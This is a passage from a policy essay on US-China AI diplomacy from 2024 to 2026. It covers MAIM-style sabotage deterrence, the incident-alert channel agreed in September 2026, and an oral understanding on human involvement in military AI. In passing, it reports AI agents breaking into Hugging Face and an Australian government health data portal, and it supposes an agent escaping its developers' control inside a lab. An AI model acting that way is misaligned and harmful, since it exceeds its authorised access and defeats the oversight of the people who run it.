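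They also argue that states would be tempted to attack a rival's project with or without MAIM. That is plausible, but it means that MAIM itself adds only the agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections, all of which need some cooperation from the states that are threatening each other.

Separation would probably make sabotage more tempting. While both blocs depend on TSMC, an attack on its factories would damage the attacker too. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch cyberattacks that could also harm themselves. If China had its own factories, the United States could attack them without losing any of its own supply, and China could attack TSMC without losing any of its own. Threats of sabotage would be more believable, and a government that misread its rival would have less reason to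 hold back.

Misreading is likely because recursion would happen out of sight, inside a data centre. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies would detect such a project 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. With these invented figures, only about 30 per cent of alarms would be correct. A government could respond to an alarm by asking about it over a hotline or suspending part of its own compliance, and it could reverse course if the alarm proved false, which it could not do after striking a data centre.

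Hendrycks and Khoja want to reduce these errors by tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They admit that states will not rush to accept such checks, but expect fear of sabotage to persuade them. However, a government that feared an attack might instead move its most advanced work to sites its rival could not find, which would be easier for a bloc that made its own chips.

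## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments talked about AI from 2024 to 2026, while their compute systems were separating. If separation makes agreement easier, we would expect their commitments to have become more demanding, but if it makes checking compliance and punishing violations harder, we would expect them to have made only promises that need neither.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

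In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI, but they published no joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The statement covered only that decision, not AI models or chips.

The clearest results of President Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing were about trade. The two sides agreed in principle to set up a Board of Trade, where officials would negotiate tariff cuts on goods that neither government treats as strategic. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May summit and a later one in September.

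*US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned before the September summit that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The American side had therefore taken compute off the agenda before the leaders met.

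China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry meant the first under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, since the Geneva talks had come earlier. The officials discussing AI were therefore the ones who negotiate tariffs. This added AI to existing talks but also tied it to a trade truce that could lapse.

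### The channel announced in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), its terms were that the two governments would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", which would next meet by November. They would also have a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

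China's foreign ministry published a one-page statement the next day. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two sides would set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The two governments therefore agreed on the substance but differed over what to call the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had adopted "super intelligence", while Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

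Trump set limits on the arrangement the same day. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." His position is close to what Oye calls deadlock, which better monitoring cannot resolve.

Neither government has publicly explained when it would use the channel, who would staff it, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

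Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. Paul Triolo suggested a lower threshold, an agent breaking into a website. The July break-in at Hugging Face, an American platform, would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted the Australian government.

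Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has a reason to report an accident, because its rival might otherwise mistake it for an attack, but no reason to announce an attack of its own. After an attack, the channel would mainly let the victim ask questions and the other side deny responsibility. Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly learn of an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

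### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

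The exchange on testing was new, but Bessent called it an expectation, not an agreement. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, covers only the dialogue and its general purpose. The exchange would not need inspectors if the two sides shared their methods but not their results, which is the less demanding of The Economist's two options.

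Bessent also said that Washington aimed "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He was talking about the economy as a whole. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after the new American rule on remote access to chips. According to the Xinhua account published by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account contains no rule on military AI.

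Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carried the Reuters report.

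Bessent's phrases differ in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, while a rule about major military action might cover only the order to begin an operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved but may not be in control.

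Neither government has settled the question in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two presidents may well have said what Bessent reported, but an oral understanding that only one side has described is weaker than the 2024 statement.

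It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Analysts had expected it around the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said the meeting there would advance the dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, but neither government seems to have announced an equivalent session on AI. Officials may have met privately, or the presidents' conversation may have replaced the session.

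As of 20 November, Trump and Xi still planned to hold a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of it. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the two governments have yet to finish the tariff cuts they proposed on about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

### Which commitments would need checking

None of these commitments limits compute. No government has agreed to cap training runs, declare data centres or count chips, and Washington set its chip rules unilaterally. The leaders were similarly cautious about nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, pledged a dialogue on nuclear risk in Shenzhen, but EconoTimes reports that their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement.

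| Commitment | Who has described it | Would it need checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments, in writing | Hard to check, but neither leader gains much by breaking it |
| Dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | No |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | Not the channel itself, but a duty to report would |
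| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent, as an expectation | No, unless they also shared results |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Bessent, orally | Yes |
| AI to remain under human control, November 2026 | Xi, as an appeal | Too general to check |

The military rule is the only specific promise on the list that either side could benefit from breaking in secret. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. An army that skips human approval saves time, and outsiders cannot see whether an officer approved an order. Liao says governments need clear limits because commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations. But he also says analysts have not yet worked out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or escalate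 a war.

Counting chips would not help verify this promise. Software that picks targets can run on far less hardware than it takes to train a leading model, and inspectors who found the hardware would still not know who gave the order. Separate supply chains therefore make the military promise neither easier nor harder to verify.

Each government can partly check whether the other is reporting through the incident channel. If a Chinese AI agent damaged an American hospital, officials in Washington would know about the damage and could see whether Beijing had warned them. They would not know about an agent that escaped its developers' control inside a Chinese laboratory and was caught there. Reports of such near misses might be the most useful for safety, but neither government could tell whether the other was withholding them.

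### A foundation or a ceiling

Washington and Beijing deal with each other directly, which supports the optimistic view in one respect. Bessent proposed the incident channel on 20 September and the White House announced it on 25 September, without needing any third country's consent. A bilateral deal may also be the only kind this American administration would accept. Trump said at APEC that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Xi called in July for shared international rules and technical standards, but he also accepted a two-party channel.

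The agreement was quick because it required so little. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Two months later they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check them. Limits on long-range missiles took until 1972. A hotline can therefore come before real limits, but the next limits were ones that each side could check from outside. A training cap would be hard to check that way, as a ban on underground tests was.

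Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that much more will follow soon. He said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China trails in AI but is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thinks dialogue can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

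McGuire's explanation depends on how each side sees the gap, and American officials describe it differently. Trump spoke of a lead of a year or more in AI. Bessent, talking about chips, told CNBC that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" and had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply. Chinese officials have more reason to wait for better terms if they judge their position by their models than by their chips. The Chinese accounts of the two summits include no offer to limit China's own developers.

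Other analysts set a lower bar for success, by which the dialogue would be worth having even if it never led to a cap. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

How long the dialogue lasts may depend on how routine it becomes. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the new working groups as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Trump, by contrast, told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. An arrangement that depends on their personal relationship is a poor basis for a limit meant to last decades.

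American policy could also move towards restraint. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, a demand that goes much further than anything the two governments have discussed. But she is one member, and Trump would still be president when the new Congress met.

### Why the timing proves little

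The talks advanced in the same year that Chinese data centres bought fewer Nvidia chips and Washington restricted remote access, but that timing doesn't show that separation helped. Many other things changed between 2024 and 2026, and several of them explain the talks more directly.

AI agents caused damage in 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in came two months before Bessent proposed the alert system. Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. An incident channel is the obvious response to such events, and Washington would have had the same reason to propose one even if every Chinese laboratory had still been training on Nvidia's chips.

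Officials had to meet in September anyway because the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to expire on 10 November. At the summit, they extended the truce by two months. Rare earths were still in dispute before Shenzhen, when Greer urged He Lifeng to keep China's past commitments on them, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026).

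Frequent summits also put pressure on both governments to show results. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks they may want to start with farm trade, which he considers easier than AI and chip controls, to show progress and build trust. A hotline that places no limits on either side would serve the same purpose.

Dependence may have done more than separation to bring the two sides together. Beijing wanted to renegotiate the chip controls because Chinese companies still needed foreign chips and machines, and Washington wanted rare earths. Two fully independent blocs would have had fewer reasons to meet. This explanation is also unproven, because Beijing agreed to the AI channel even though Washington had kept chip controls out of the talks.

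In November, Washington tightened its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Xi still received Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety, so this step towards separation did not stop the talks. But the written results on AI were less substantial in Shenzhen than in Washington two months earlier, and the published accounts do not show whether the chip rule was the reason.
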